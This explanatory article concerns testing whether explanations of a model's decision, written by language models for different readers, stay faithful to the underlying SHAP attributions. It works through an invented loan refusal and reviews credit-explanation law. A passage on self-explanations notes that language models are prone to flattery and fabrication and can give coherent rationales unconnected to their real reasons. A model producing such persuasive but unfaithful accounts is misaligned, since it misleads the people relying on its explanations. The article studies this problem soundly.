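# Checking that explanations of a model written for different audiences are faithful to the model

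## What an explanation for a particular audience is, and what it can get wrong

An explanation of a model's decision is an account of why the model produced a particular output for a particular case. Here, a model is software that has learned from past cases to turn inputs, such as a person's income, age or blood pressure, into an output, such as a probability. Lenders use models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals use them to estimate the risk of a stroke. Most of these models are too complicated for anyone to tell from their workings why they produced a particular output. The research field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for finding the reason.

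Those methods usually produce a table of numbers, which few of the people affected by a decision can read. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, now turn such tables into prose, and can write several texts about one decision, each for a different reader. These texts are audience versions. Readers differ in what they need. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares a loan applicant with a scientist. The applicant wants to know what to change and needs a short list with no false items, since acting on a false one would achieve nothing. The scientist, who is studying a model of protein interactions, can use her own knowledge to weed out false items, so missing items harm her more than false ones.

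Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers have never settled on these terms. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists about a dozen competing ones, including "fidelity" for faithfulness and "persuasiveness" for plausibility. Neither property concerns whether the model's decision was right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explanation can faithfully report the reasoning behind a wrong prediction.

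### An invented loan decision and its SHAP values

In an invented example, a bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default (fail to repay). Its average estimate over all applicants is 0.20. It estimates 0.45 for one applicant, and the bank declines the loan. The extra 0.25 comes from that applicant's values for the model's five inputs: income, savings, existing debt, missed payments and length of credit history.

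The usual way to divide up such a difference is a feature attribution, a set of numbers for how much each input pushed one output up or down. Two of the numbers are easy here. Income and savings act additively, which means that each shifts the output by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. This applicant's income lowers the risk by 0.05 and the savings lower it by 0.03. The other three inputs depend on one another:

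| Inputs taken into account | Added to the risk (invented case) |
|---|---|
| Debt | 0.11 |
| Missed payments | 0.09 |
| Short credit history | 0.04 |
| Debt and missed payments | 0.26 |
| Debt and short history | 0.19 |
| Missed payments and short history | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.33 |

Debt and missed payments together add 0.26, which is 0.06 more than the sum of their separate effects. How much of that extra 0.06 is credited to debt depends on which factor is added first. Debt contributes 0.11 if it is added first and 0.17 if it is added after missed payments.

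Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, resolve the matter by averaging over orders. Their method, SHAP (for Shapley additive explanations, after a solution concept in game theory), starts from a base value, the output one would expect while knowing nothing about the applicant. It then brings in the inputs one at a time until it arrives at the actual output, and credits each input with the change that occurs when it comes in. If the model is not additive, or the inputs are correlated, the size of the change depends on what came before. The SHAP value of an input is therefore its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs can come in. In symbols:

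$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $i$ is the input being scored, and $S$ runs over every group of inputs that leaves out $i$, including the empty group. The value function $v(S)$ is the output we expect from the model when we know only the inputs in $S$. The square bracket is the change in that expected output when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

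Five inputs can come in 120 different orders. Income and savings have no influence on what debt adds, however, so for debt it is enough to go through the six orders of the three inputs that interact:

| Order | Change when debt comes in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, missed payments, history | 0.11 − 0 | 0.11 |
| Debt, history, missed payments | 0.11 − 0 | 0.11 |
| Missed payments, debt, history | 0.26 − 0.09 | 0.17 |
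| History, debt, missed payments | 0.19 − 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Missed payments, history, debt | 0.33 − 0.15 | 0.18 |
| History, missed payments, debt | 0.33 − 0.15 | 0.18 |

The six results sum to 0.90, and dividing by six gives 0.15, the SHAP value of debt. The same procedure gives 0.12 for missed payments, 0.06 for the short credit history, −0.05 for income and −0.03 for savings. The five values add up to 0.25, the difference between the average of 0.20 and the applicant's 0.45.

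Lundberg and Lee call the property that the values add up in this way local accuracy, and they define two others. Missingness requires that an absent input get a value of zero. Consistency requires that an input's value not fall if the model changes so that the input's contribution increases or stays the same, whatever the other inputs are. They prove that only one additive attribution has all three properties, the one in the formula.

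### One record, three versions

To compare explanations written for different readers, a checker needs them all to be based on the same facts. Every version therefore draws on an evidence record, a fixed record of the prediction, the input values and the attributions. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes XstrAI, a system that explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. It stores each case on an "ExplanationCard" that stays the same for all three audiences, so any difference between the texts comes from how the system communicates the case. Patients get readable, non-alarming language, clinicians get more medical detail, and data scientists get a text that explicitly states the direction, rank and size of each attribution.

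Three versions of the invented loan decision might run as follows.

| Reader | Text (invented) |
|---|---|
| Data scientist | Predicted default risk 0.45; base value 0.20. SHAP values: debt +0.15, missed payments +0.12, short credit history +0.06, income −0.05, savings −0.03. The three positive factors interact: their separate effects sum to 0.24, their joint effect is 0.33. |
| Loan officer | The model puts the risk of default at 45%, against an average of 20%. Existing debt raised the estimate most, followed by missed payments and a short credit history. Income and savings lowered it slightly. |
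| Applicant | Declined mainly because of your missed payments, your debts and your income. |

The invented letter to the applicant sounds reasonable, since everybody knows that banks turn away people who earn too little. It is wrong about income. Income counted in this applicant's favour, and without it the estimate would have stood at 0.50. The letter also omits the credit history and puts missed payments ahead of debt, which one might forgive in a single sentence for a lay reader. Turning a factor that helped into a reason for refusal is harder to forgive. An applicant who believes the letter may spend her effort disputing the bank's record of her salary, while her debts, the largest factor against her, go unexamined. (A still higher income might well lower the risk further. A SHAP value compares her with the average applicant and does not settle that.)

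Musicco and colleagues report a real case of this mistake from the stroke data. The draft for the patient listed all the leading factors under a heading that presented them as the reasons for the model's positive prediction. Two of them, hypertension and gender, had negative SHAP values and had pushed the output away from that prediction. A second LLM, which XstrAI uses to review drafts, caught the error and returned the text for rewriting.

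A letter in plain language can avoid this error. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had LLMs write letters to refused applicants from SHAP values. One of their datasets was of loan applications from 1970s Germany. A letter by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the length of the requested loan as the main factor against the applicant, who asked for 48 months when approved applicants averaged around 18. It then discusses the applicant's checking account balance and adds that the credit history worked in the applicant's favour. The invented letter needed a similar sentence about income. But across their datasets, Van den Bulck and colleagues also found LLMs making plausible but false statements. Particular input values triggered these statements, and because those values are more common in some social groups than in others, the unfaithful letters were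 too.

### Where the error enters

A reader's belief about the model depends on two intermediate products, the attribution and the text. Errors can occur when the attribution is computed, when the text is written, or when the reader interprets it.

The attribution may misdescribe the model. A uniqueness theorem supports the SHAP formula, but it assumes that the value function $v$ has already been chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of such methods, stresses that the choice of $v$ remains open and has consequences. In the invented case, someone has to decide what output to expect when the missed payments are known and the debt is not. They could average over the debts of all applicants, or over the debts of people with a similar record of missed payments, who probably owe more. The two options give different SHAP values for the same model, and the bank's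 report could show either. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way and offer the first as a simplification that treats the inputs as independent. They also note that exact computation is hard, so software often has to approximate the values.

Even an exact attribution leaves out information about the model. In the invented case, the three interacting factors together add 0.09 more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP assigns 0.04 of this to debt, 0.03 to missed payments and 0.02 to credit history, but the five final numbers don't show that the factors interacted. Only the extra sentence in the data scientist's version does. Checking whether an attribution reflects the model at all requires running the model again, for instance in a deletion test, which replaces inputs in their claimed order of importance and tracks how fast the output changes.

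The text may misdescribe the attribution. The invented letter fails in this way, since the record behind it was correct. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that LLM narratives can distort otherwise faithful XAI outputs by over-interpreting them, leaving things out or inventing causal claims. Agreement scores test for such errors by comparing the directions, ranks and values in the text with those in the record. But as Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) make plain in *How good is my story?*, a text that matches its SHAP table is faithful to the model only on the assumption that the table is. If the attribution is wrong, a false explanation can still get a perfect score.

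These texts also contain statements that no table can confirm. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues give a narrative about a football match for which a model predicts a 55% probability that a team will win a Man of the Match award. The narrative says that the team's two goals raised the probability and that its eight attempts, fewer than the average of 12.3, lowered it. Both statements match the table. The narrative then adds that the effect of the goals is logical because scoring is a key factor in a team's performance. This addition comes from the LLM's general knowledge. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions and count them under plausibility. The equivalent in the invented loan letter would be a clause such as "because people who have missed payments tend to miss more". This may be true of borrowers, but nothing in the record shows that the model learned it, and a reader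 will have trouble telling it apart from the statements backed by evidence.

The reader may misread an accurate text. Suppose someone sees "debt +0.15" in the data scientist's version and concludes that the risk would fall by 0.15 if debt were left out. With debt left out and the other four factors in place, the invented model's output is 0.27, a fall of 0.18. The 0.15 is debt's effect averaged over the orders in which the factors can be added, not the effect of removing debt alone.

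*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the general form of this problem. People who read an account of a machine's steps attribute an intention to it, as they would to a person, and the machine may not behave accordingly. The paper's main example is a type of text classifier in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor then makes a decision from those words alone. The highlight is faithful in the strict sense that the predictor provably received nothing else. A reader assumes that the meaning of the highlighted words determined the decision. But the selector could have made the decision and encoded it in the position of the highlight, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one answer and the end for the other. To test whether the highlighting could carry such a code, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a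 separate classifier on the pattern of highlighting, without the words. On film reviews, it predicted the decisions of one published system 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They acknowledge that this shows only that the predictor could have relied on the pattern, not that it did.

Testing people can reveal errors in how they read an explanation, which comparing the text with the record cannot. The standard test is simulatability, which measures how well someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's output.

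A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own answer, as opposed to an LLM's description of another model's SHAP values. It isn't based on a table of attributions, so a checker can only compare it with the model's behaviour. Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. First, the model has no access to the process that generated its answer, and it produces the explanation in the same way as it produced the answer. Second, asking for an explanation can change the answer, which makes the two hard to separate. Third, LLMs are prone to flattery, fabrication and bias, any of which can produce a coherent rationale unconnected to the cause of the answer.

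### Why a convincing explanation need not be a faithful one

Jacovi and Goldberg argue, in their paper on faithfulness, that no one can judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model by reading it and deciding whether it makes sense. To do that, a person would have to know how the model reached its output, and would then not need the explanation. People instead judge plausibility, which is how well the explanation fits their own idea of how such a decision should be made. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that compare explanations with ones that humans wrote, or that rely on the correct answers to the task, because both bring in what the model should have done. In the invented case, a panel of loan officers might well approve the letter to the applicant because low income is a common reason for refusing a loan, but their approval would be evidence about lending practice,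 not about how the model made its decision.

Better performance with explanations than without them does not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed basis for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and their decisions improve because the highlights indicate whether the answer is correct. Yet every highlight is false and gives no information about why the model gave its answer, because the model did not use the highlighted text in the way the display implies.

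A convincing explanation is probably somewhat more likely to be faithful than an absurd one if the model has learned roughly what human experts know, because its real reasons will often be the ones that experts find natural. But that inference relies on prior knowledge of the model, which doesn't help when the model has learned something nobody expected, and those are the cases where people most want explanations. If the invented model had learned to treat a high income as a sign of danger, the faithful letter would have looked like a misprint and the unfaithful one would have been accepted. A system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones also learns to make them plausible, with no guarantee that they are faithful. In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a conflict between an explainer, who may want to persuade, and a recipient, who wants to understand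 the decision, including when it is mistaken.

Small experiments show that explanations can be plausible without being faithful to the model. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), a feasibility study on intensive-care data, 14 explanations by an LLM could be compared with the prediction model's SHAP values. They scored 0.671 on average for plausibility but 0.171 for alignment with the SHAP values, and half had no factor in common with the model's leading ones. Yet 13 of the 14 matched the direction of the model's risk label, so a doctor would have seen a sensible text that fitted the prediction. The figures are rough because there were so few cases, and they show unfaithfulness only to the extent that the SHAP values describe the model.

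*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used explanations of the wrong forecast as a placebo. Two LLMs, standing in for human readers, estimated how far off a forecast of household electricity use had been. They always had the inputs, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's general accuracy. In some trials they also got an explanation of that forecast, and in others an explanation of a different one. Mean confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Accuracy hardly changed, at 45%, 48% and 46%. The confidence gain from the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance, but confidence did not differ significantly between the wrong explanation and the right one. People may respond differently, but if they responded the same way, their confidence in an explanation would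 not show that it was about the right forecast.

An explanation's plausibility, unlike its faithfulness, also depends on the audience. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms. A layperson finds it convincing, but a doctor recognises that it is flawed. The explanation written for an applicant therefore tends to go to the reader least able to notice a flaw. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, whereas an implausible one would at least have made the judge suspicious.

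Jacovi and Goldberg also caution against expecting perfect faithfulness. An explanation approximates what the model did, so it always loses information, and anyone who looks for a counterexample to its faithfulness will find one. They therefore want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, with some way to say when an explanation is faithful enough for its use. The invented letter correctly states that debt and missed payments counted against the applicant. Calling it simply unfaithful would fail to distinguish it from a letter that got all three factors wrong.

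## Deciding what every version must keep

A one-sentence letter cannot include everything in an evidence record. A checker who counted every omission as an error would fail almost any text written for a lay reader, so someone has to decide which differences matter. They should decide before reading the texts, because a standard set afterwards is easy to adjust so that the letters pass.

### Ways in which a text can depart from the record

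A person or language model that turns the record into prose can change it in at least seven ways. The middle column of the table gives cases where the reader ends up knowing less than the record contains, and the right-hand column gives cases where she ends up believing something false about the model or the decision.

| Change | Acceptable selection (invented) | Misrepresentation (invented) |
|---|---|---|
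| Omitting a factor | Leaving out savings, which moved the estimate by 0.03 | Leaving out missed payments, which raised it by 0.12 |
| Reordering factors | "Your short credit history, debts and missed payments all raised the estimate" | "Above all, your short credit history raised the estimate" |
| Dropping numbers | "Debt raised the estimate most" | "Debt raised the estimate slightly" |
| Blurring or reversing a direction | "We used data on your income, savings, debts, missed payments and credit history" | "Your income was a factor in our refusal" |
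| Turning attribution into causation | "Your debts raised the model's estimate" | "Debts like yours cause people to default" |
| Changing the stated certainty | "The model puts your risk well above average" | "The model predicts that you will default" |
| Adding advice | "Check that the missed payments on your record are yours" | "Clear your debts and we will lend to you" |

How much an omission matters depends on the size of the factor. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, offer a measure for this, which they call effective complexity:

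$$k^* = \min\{\,k : \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(y^*, f(x_{M_k}, X_{\text{rest}}))\,] < \epsilon\,\}$$

Here $y^*$ is the model's actual output and $M_k$ is the set of $k$ inputs with the largest attributions. Those inputs keep their actual values while the rest vary, and $\ell$ measures how far the resulting output is from $y^*$. The effective complexity $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ that keeps the average error below a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. The remaining inputs may have a small effect, so an explanation that leaves them out loses some detail but stays within the tolerance.

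A cruder check that looks only at the average output can give the wrong result. The table adds the invented case's factors in order of size and compares the expected risk with the applicant's 0.45.

| Factors taken into account (invented case) | Expected risk | Distance from 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Debt, missed payments | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Debt, missed payments, credit history | 0.53 | 0.08 |
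| Debt, missed payments, credit history, income | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| All five | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Debt and missed payments come closer to the output than three or even four factors do, because the effects of the omitted factors almost cancel. Credit history raised the risk, while income and savings lowered it. A letter that named only debt and missed payments would account for the output nearly perfectly but omit credit history, which was also a reason for the refusal. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez avoid this problem by averaging the error instead of the output. With squared error, for example, estimates that are too high cannot offset estimates that are too low.

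The order and size of effects are harder to leave out than they look, because readers tend to take the first item in a list as the most important unless told otherwise, and a writer who drops a number usually replaces it with an adverb. In the loan officer's version, income and savings lowered the estimate "slightly". Together they lowered it by 0.08, whereas the short credit history, which is described without such an adverb, raised it by only 0.06. Few people would call that a misrepresentation, but a series of such choices could make a borderline applicant look hopeless.

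The direction of a factor's effect can't be approximated, because the factor either raised the estimate or lowered it. A text can leave direction out if it only lists the data used and doesn't call them reasons. In a refusal letter, though, a vague phrase such as "your income was a factor" is as bad as stating the wrong direction, because the reader will infer from the refusal that their income counted against them.

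The misrepresentations of cause and certainty in the table both occur when the writer turns a record of the model's estimate into a statement about the borrower. An attribution can support the claim that debt raised the estimate relative to the model's average estimate, but it contains no evidence about why people default. An estimated default risk of 45% means that repayment is more likely than default according to the model, so a letter saying that the model predicted default would contradict it, even though the bank declined the loan.

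Advice to the applicant has no counterpart in the record. Explaining how to correct an error or lodge a complaint makes no claim about the model, so it doesn't need to be checked for faithfulness. But advising her to reduce her debts implies that doing so would change the model's output, and that claim needs separate evidence.

### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, divides explanations into descriptive and persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some faithfulness to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or ways of thinking. The term covers manipulation as well as innocent changes, such as simplifying an explanation so that people can follow it. Herman calls simplification one of the most common persuasive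 treatments.

Herman sees a direct conflict between describing a model as well as possible and tailoring the description to its reader. Researchers often evaluate explanations by testing them on people, who better understand and trust models that match their expectations. If a reader's picture of the model is wrong, an explanation can score better by matching that picture. Researchers then imitate the methods that scored best, and the bias accumulates without anyone intending it. Herman's position paper reports no experiment, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would also apply to a bank that kept whichever letters drew the fewest complaints.

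One of Herman's two remedies is to write the reader's influence into the formula that the explanation system minimises:

$$C_{user} \sum_i \bigl(y_{user}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

In this term, $y_{user}(x_i)$ is the output the reader expects for case $i$, and $\hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)$ is the output the explanation would lead one to predict. $C_{user}$, a number from 0 to 1, is the reader's "conviction", or tendency to trust her own judgement over the explanation. The term disappears when $C_{user}$ is zero, and the penalty for contradicting her grows as it rises. If an applicant were convinced that banks turn away low earners, the term would push the invented letter towards blaming her income, but anyone could see how strong this effect was and remove it by setting $C_{user}$ to zero. Herman acknowledges that any trait of readers the formula omits will go on influencing explanations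 unnoticed, and that finding out what readers know is expensive.

The other remedy is for the developer to first produce the most faithful explanation the chosen format allows, and then adapt it to the reader. In Herman's example, the developer starts with a decision tree (a branching series of questions about the inputs) that is 40 levels deep, then cuts it to 10. An evidence record with several audience versions follows the same plan. A checker can compare the two stages to see exactly what the adaptation removed.

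Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness and simplicity conflict. Subhash and colleagues find that the two are often in tension. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measure them as separate properties, and one of their experiments suggests that losing detail doesn't necessarily make an explanation wrong. They explained a classifier that identifies which of twelve copyists wrote a sample of the twelfth-century Avila Bible. They used LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, with several versions of the data. In one version they overwrote three randomly selected inputs with a meaningless value, and in another they replaced exact values with ranges. By their measure, the ranges kept less information about the classifier's output (0.41, against 0.51 for the overwritten data and 0.49 for the original). Yet in the case they examined, the explanation based on ranges was closer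 to the classifier's true rules, while the one based on overwritten data got the directions of some inputs' effects wrong. This was only one case, with a classifier that was right about 60% of the time.

The disagreement is partly about whether faithfulness means reproducing everything the model does, in which case every cut reduces it, or stating only what is true of the model, in which case a short text can be entirely faithful. Herman's own definitions allow the second view. Herman defines a descriptive explanation as the most faithful one in its format, and a format can limit complexity, for example to trees less than ten levels deep. A one-sentence letter would then be descriptive if no other sentence of its length were more faithful.

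Some conflict remains on either view. The interaction between the three factors in the invented case is hard to explain to an applicant in a few words, and a letter that lists the factors one by one will imply that their effects simply add up. A standard for lay readers has to allow this, or it will rule out short letters.

### Should the factors a person can change come first?

This question barely arises in the invented case, because debt weighed most and is also what the applicant can do most about. If her short credit history had instead added 0.15 to the risk and her debt only 0.06, the larger factor would be one she could improve only by waiting. Should her letter still begin with debt?

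The argument for opening a refusal letter with something the applicant can change is that she needs to know what to change. She may also, as Subhash and colleagues note, lack the time or inclination to work through a long explanation. If she reads only the first line, it should be one she can use. If that line is about the length of her credit history, she may learn only that there is nothing she can do. NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors, describes one purpose of refusal notices in the United States as helping consumers improve their credit status or correct lenders' mistakes.

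The first reason in a refusal letter looks like the main one. If the letter lists debts first, an applicant might spend a year paying hers off, apply again, and be refused because of her credit history. Changing a factor that added only 0.06 is less likely to reverse the decision than changing one that added 0.15.

The reordering could also conceal something she would want to contest. If the model relies mainly on her age or address, that may be unfair, but a letter that leads with her debts makes the refusal look like a result of her own conduct. Someone also has to decide what counts as changeable, because a debt that one borrower could clear in a month may take another years to repay.

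The case against seems stronger for any passage that explains why the bank refused. The case in favour is really about what the applicant should do next, which is a separate question, and a letter can answer it in a separate paragraph. The reasons would then appear in order of weight, followed by the steps open to her. If there is room for only one of these, it should be the reasons. (Whether language models move changeable factors up of their own accord is something a checker can measure by comparing versions.)

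### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders that refuse credit to give reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, explained in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that the reasons must be specific and indicate the principal grounds for the refusal. It warned that ticking boxes on its sample form would be enough only if the ticked reasons met that test.

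The official commentary on Regulation B is stricter about accuracy. The CDIA, a trade association for the consumer data industry, reproduces a passage in which the CFPB quotes the commentary. A lender must disclose the specific, actual reasons even if the applicant may not see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness. A lender therefore cannot replace a strange reason with a more plausible one, or a reason the applicant cannot change with a more useful one.

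The CFPB had applied these duties to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if an algorithm makes those reasons difficult to identify. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's policy was to reissue guidance only where necessary to reduce compliance burdens. The list does not include Regulation B or its official commentary, so the withdrawal removed the agency's statement that complexity is no excuse but did not by itself change the underlying duty.

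The main EU authority is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her uncreditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that implied very good credit standing. The explanation was clear enough, but it did not fit the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what that phrase meant.

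The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used, and the complexity of the process does not excuse the company from explaining it. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible as well as accurate. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the company to disclose its formula and the value it gave her for each factor. The Court held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the requirement. A bank therefore could not meet its duty to the invented applicant by sending her the data scientist's version. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the woman in the Austrian case how far different personal data would have led to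 a different result.

If a company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that part to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore examine material that the person never receives.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right when a decision relies on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The article sets no separate test of accuracy, although an explanation that misstated the main elements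 could hardly be meaningful. The article also concerns the whole decision, so if a loan officer overrode the model or added a consideration of his own, a letter that described only the model could be faithful to it and still not satisfy the article.

The start date of Article 86 is 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed parts of the Act because standards and national authorities were not ready. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, for Annex III systems, the delay to 2 December 2027 covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general date. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the delayed sections, and a lender could argue that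 the right has nothing to apply to until they take effect. Under Article 111, moreover, the Act will reach most systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

### A standard for the loan case

None of these laws specifies how large a factor must be before a letter has to name it. The bank has to choose a figure itself. For the invented loan decision, a workable standard has three rules:

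- Name every factor that added more than 0.05 to the risk.
- Give the right direction for every factor named.
- Promise no effect from changing a factor.

The applicant's letter reads, "Declined mainly because of your missed payments, your debts and your income." It names debt (+0.15) and missed payments (+0.12) but omits the short credit history (+0.06), so it breaks the rule on naming factors. It also breaks the rule on direction, because it presents income as a reason for the refusal when income lowered the risk by 0.05. It makes no promises, and it can list missed payments before debt because the standard doesn't specify an order. The letter fails because of the two broken rules, though agreement scores can later measure how far it departs from the record. The loan officer's and data scientist's versions both pass.

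This invented replacement would also pass: "We declined your application mainly because of your existing debts and your missed payments. Your short credit history also counted against you. Your income and savings counted in your favour." The standard requires only the factors that raised the risk, so the bank could omit the last sentence. But it is worth keeping in the EU, where the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the bank used.

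The ban on promises still lets the bank tell the applicant how different data would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggests lenders can do. Such a statement concerns a past decision, and the bank can verify it by running the model again. It cannot take the answer from the SHAP values. Even the estimate of 0.27 without debt does not give the answer, because it is the model's expected output when the debt is unknown, and a real applicant always has a particular debt, even if it is zero. If the bank reruns the model with half her debt and everything else unchanged, and gets 0.29, low enough for a loan, it can add that result to the evidence record and report it in the letter. It still cannot promise her a loan next year, when her other circumstances may have changed and the bank may be using a different model.

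The three rules would not suit every model. If ten factors each added 0.03 to the risk, a letter could name none of them and pass, so the bank would need a different rule, perhaps one based on the factors' combined share. A letter could also pass while giving an invented reason about human behaviour, such as the claim that people who miss payments tend to miss more. Whether a factor exceeds the cut-off also depends on how the bank computes the attribution. The credit history exceeds it by only 0.01, and a different choice of value function could put it below the cut-off without any change in the model.

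## Testing whether the attribution reflects the model

The bank's three rules only compare a letter with the SHAP values. To test whether those values reflect the model, a checker has to change the model's inputs and see what happens to the output.

Checking that the attribution values add up correctly is popular and doesn't require running the model again, but it proves little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that some evaluations treat this property, called local accuracy, as a measure of faithfulness, although methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially. An attribution that credited the invented applicant's entire extra 0.25 to her income would also pass.

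### Deletion

A deletion test replaces each input with a neutral value, such as the average among all applicants, one at a time in their claimed order of importance. If the order is right, the model's output falls quickly. The usual score is the average height of the curve that plots the output against the number of inputs replaced, and lower is better.

The table runs the test on the invented loan decision, once in the order of the SHAP values and once in the order of the faulty letter to the applicant. It assumes that giving the model an input's average value has the same effect as withholding the input. (In many real models the two differ.)

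| Inputs replaced (invented case) | Risk, SHAP order | Risk, letter's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| One | 0.27 (debt) | 0.31 (missed payments) |
| Two | 0.16 (missed payments) | 0.16 (debt) |
| Three | 0.12 (credit history) | 0.21 (income) |
| Mean of the four outputs | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The SHAP order scores better, but only by 0.03, which is a small difference given that the letter presented a helpful factor as a reason for refusal. The individual steps show this error more clearly. Replacing income, the letter's third factor, raises the risk from 0.16 to 0.21, so her income must have been lowering it. The letter also puts missed payments ahead of debt, but this much milder error accounts for only 0.01 of the difference in the means.

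Replacing debt, the first step in the SHAP order, lowers the risk by 0.18, although debt's SHAP value is 0.15. Both numbers are right, because replacing debt removes the whole 0.07 that it adds by interacting with the other two factors, while its SHAP value includes only 0.04 of that. If the bank replaced each of the five inputs separately and added up the changes, it would get 0.31, more than the 0.25 available, because this counts the interactions more than once.

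### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two related tests ignore the order and look only at which inputs an explanation names. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace both to work by DeYoung and colleagues on explanations that pick out words in a text. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the actual input and $R$ the set of inputs the explanation names. Then

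$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

where $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input with the named parts removed and $x^{R}$ is the input with only the named parts left. Comprehensiveness should be high, since removing the real reasons ought to change the output a lot. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, since the real reasons ought to produce the output without help.

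| Factors named (invented case) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, missed payments, credit history | 0.45 − 0.12 = 0.33 | 0.45 − 0.53 = −0.08 |
| Missed payments, debt, income (the letter) | 0.45 − 0.21 = 0.24 | 0.45 − 0.41 = 0.04 |

The three factors that actually raised the risk score better on both measures. But the sufficiency result depends on keeping the minus sign. Those three factors alone give a risk of 0.53, higher than the applicant's actual 0.45, because income and savings no longer lower it. If a checker used only the distance from the actual output, the letter would score better, at 0.04 against 0.08, even though it wrongly blames her income.

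### What to put in place of an input

Replacing an input can create an applicant who could not exist. The average number of missed payments might be 0.4, but a real applicant's count is a whole number. An average debt combined with a credit history of two months may be just as unrealistic. The model was not trained on such applicants, so its output may change because the input is unusual rather than because information was removed.

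The replacement for deleted input, known as the baseline, also affects which attribution method looks best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. They replaced the deleted pixels with several baselines, including random noise, a single value and the local average, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline.

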